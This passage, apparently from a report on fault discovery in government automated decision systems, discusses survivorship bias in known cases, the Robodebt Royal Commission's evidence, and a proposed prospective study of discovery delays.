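All twelve cases in the table were discovered, so they cannot represent the faults that remain hidden. Suppose ten faults began in 2016. Five were obvious and took a year to discover, and the other five will take 15 years. A researcher in 2026 would find only the first five, with an average discovery time of one year, although the average for all ten is eight. The missing cases are the ones where opacity, or a failure to look, delays discovery most.

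Other gaps in the evidence make the delay look longer than it usually is. Agencies rarely publish reports on mistakes they find and fix quickly. Scandals attract inquiries, and officials who conceal a fault help turn it into a scandal, so unwillingness to admit faults is probably more common in famous cases than in ordinary ones.

The depth of an investigation also affects which explanation seems right. The Robodebt Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, and the evidence it gathered included the doubts from 2014. A small audit team that examined only the software and the complaints might have concluded that the department first learned of the problem in December 2016. Some of the cases with a blank in the warning column may also have had warnings, in emails that nobody has asked for.

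A comparison of many failed systems would help, but it would need to include dates as well as causes. Gules-Guctas's study of 71 American court dockets is mainly about how systems fail, not how long agencies take to recognise a failure.

A better study would choose systems when they launch, before anyone knows which will fail. Researchers could follow 100 systems for ten years, recalculate a random sample of each system's decisions every year, and record when staff first raised a problem and when the agency acted. Systems with no known fault would stay in the data. If researchers also gave half of the agencies a complete traceability table at the start, the difference in discovery time between the two groups would measure how much of the delay better documentation can remove.
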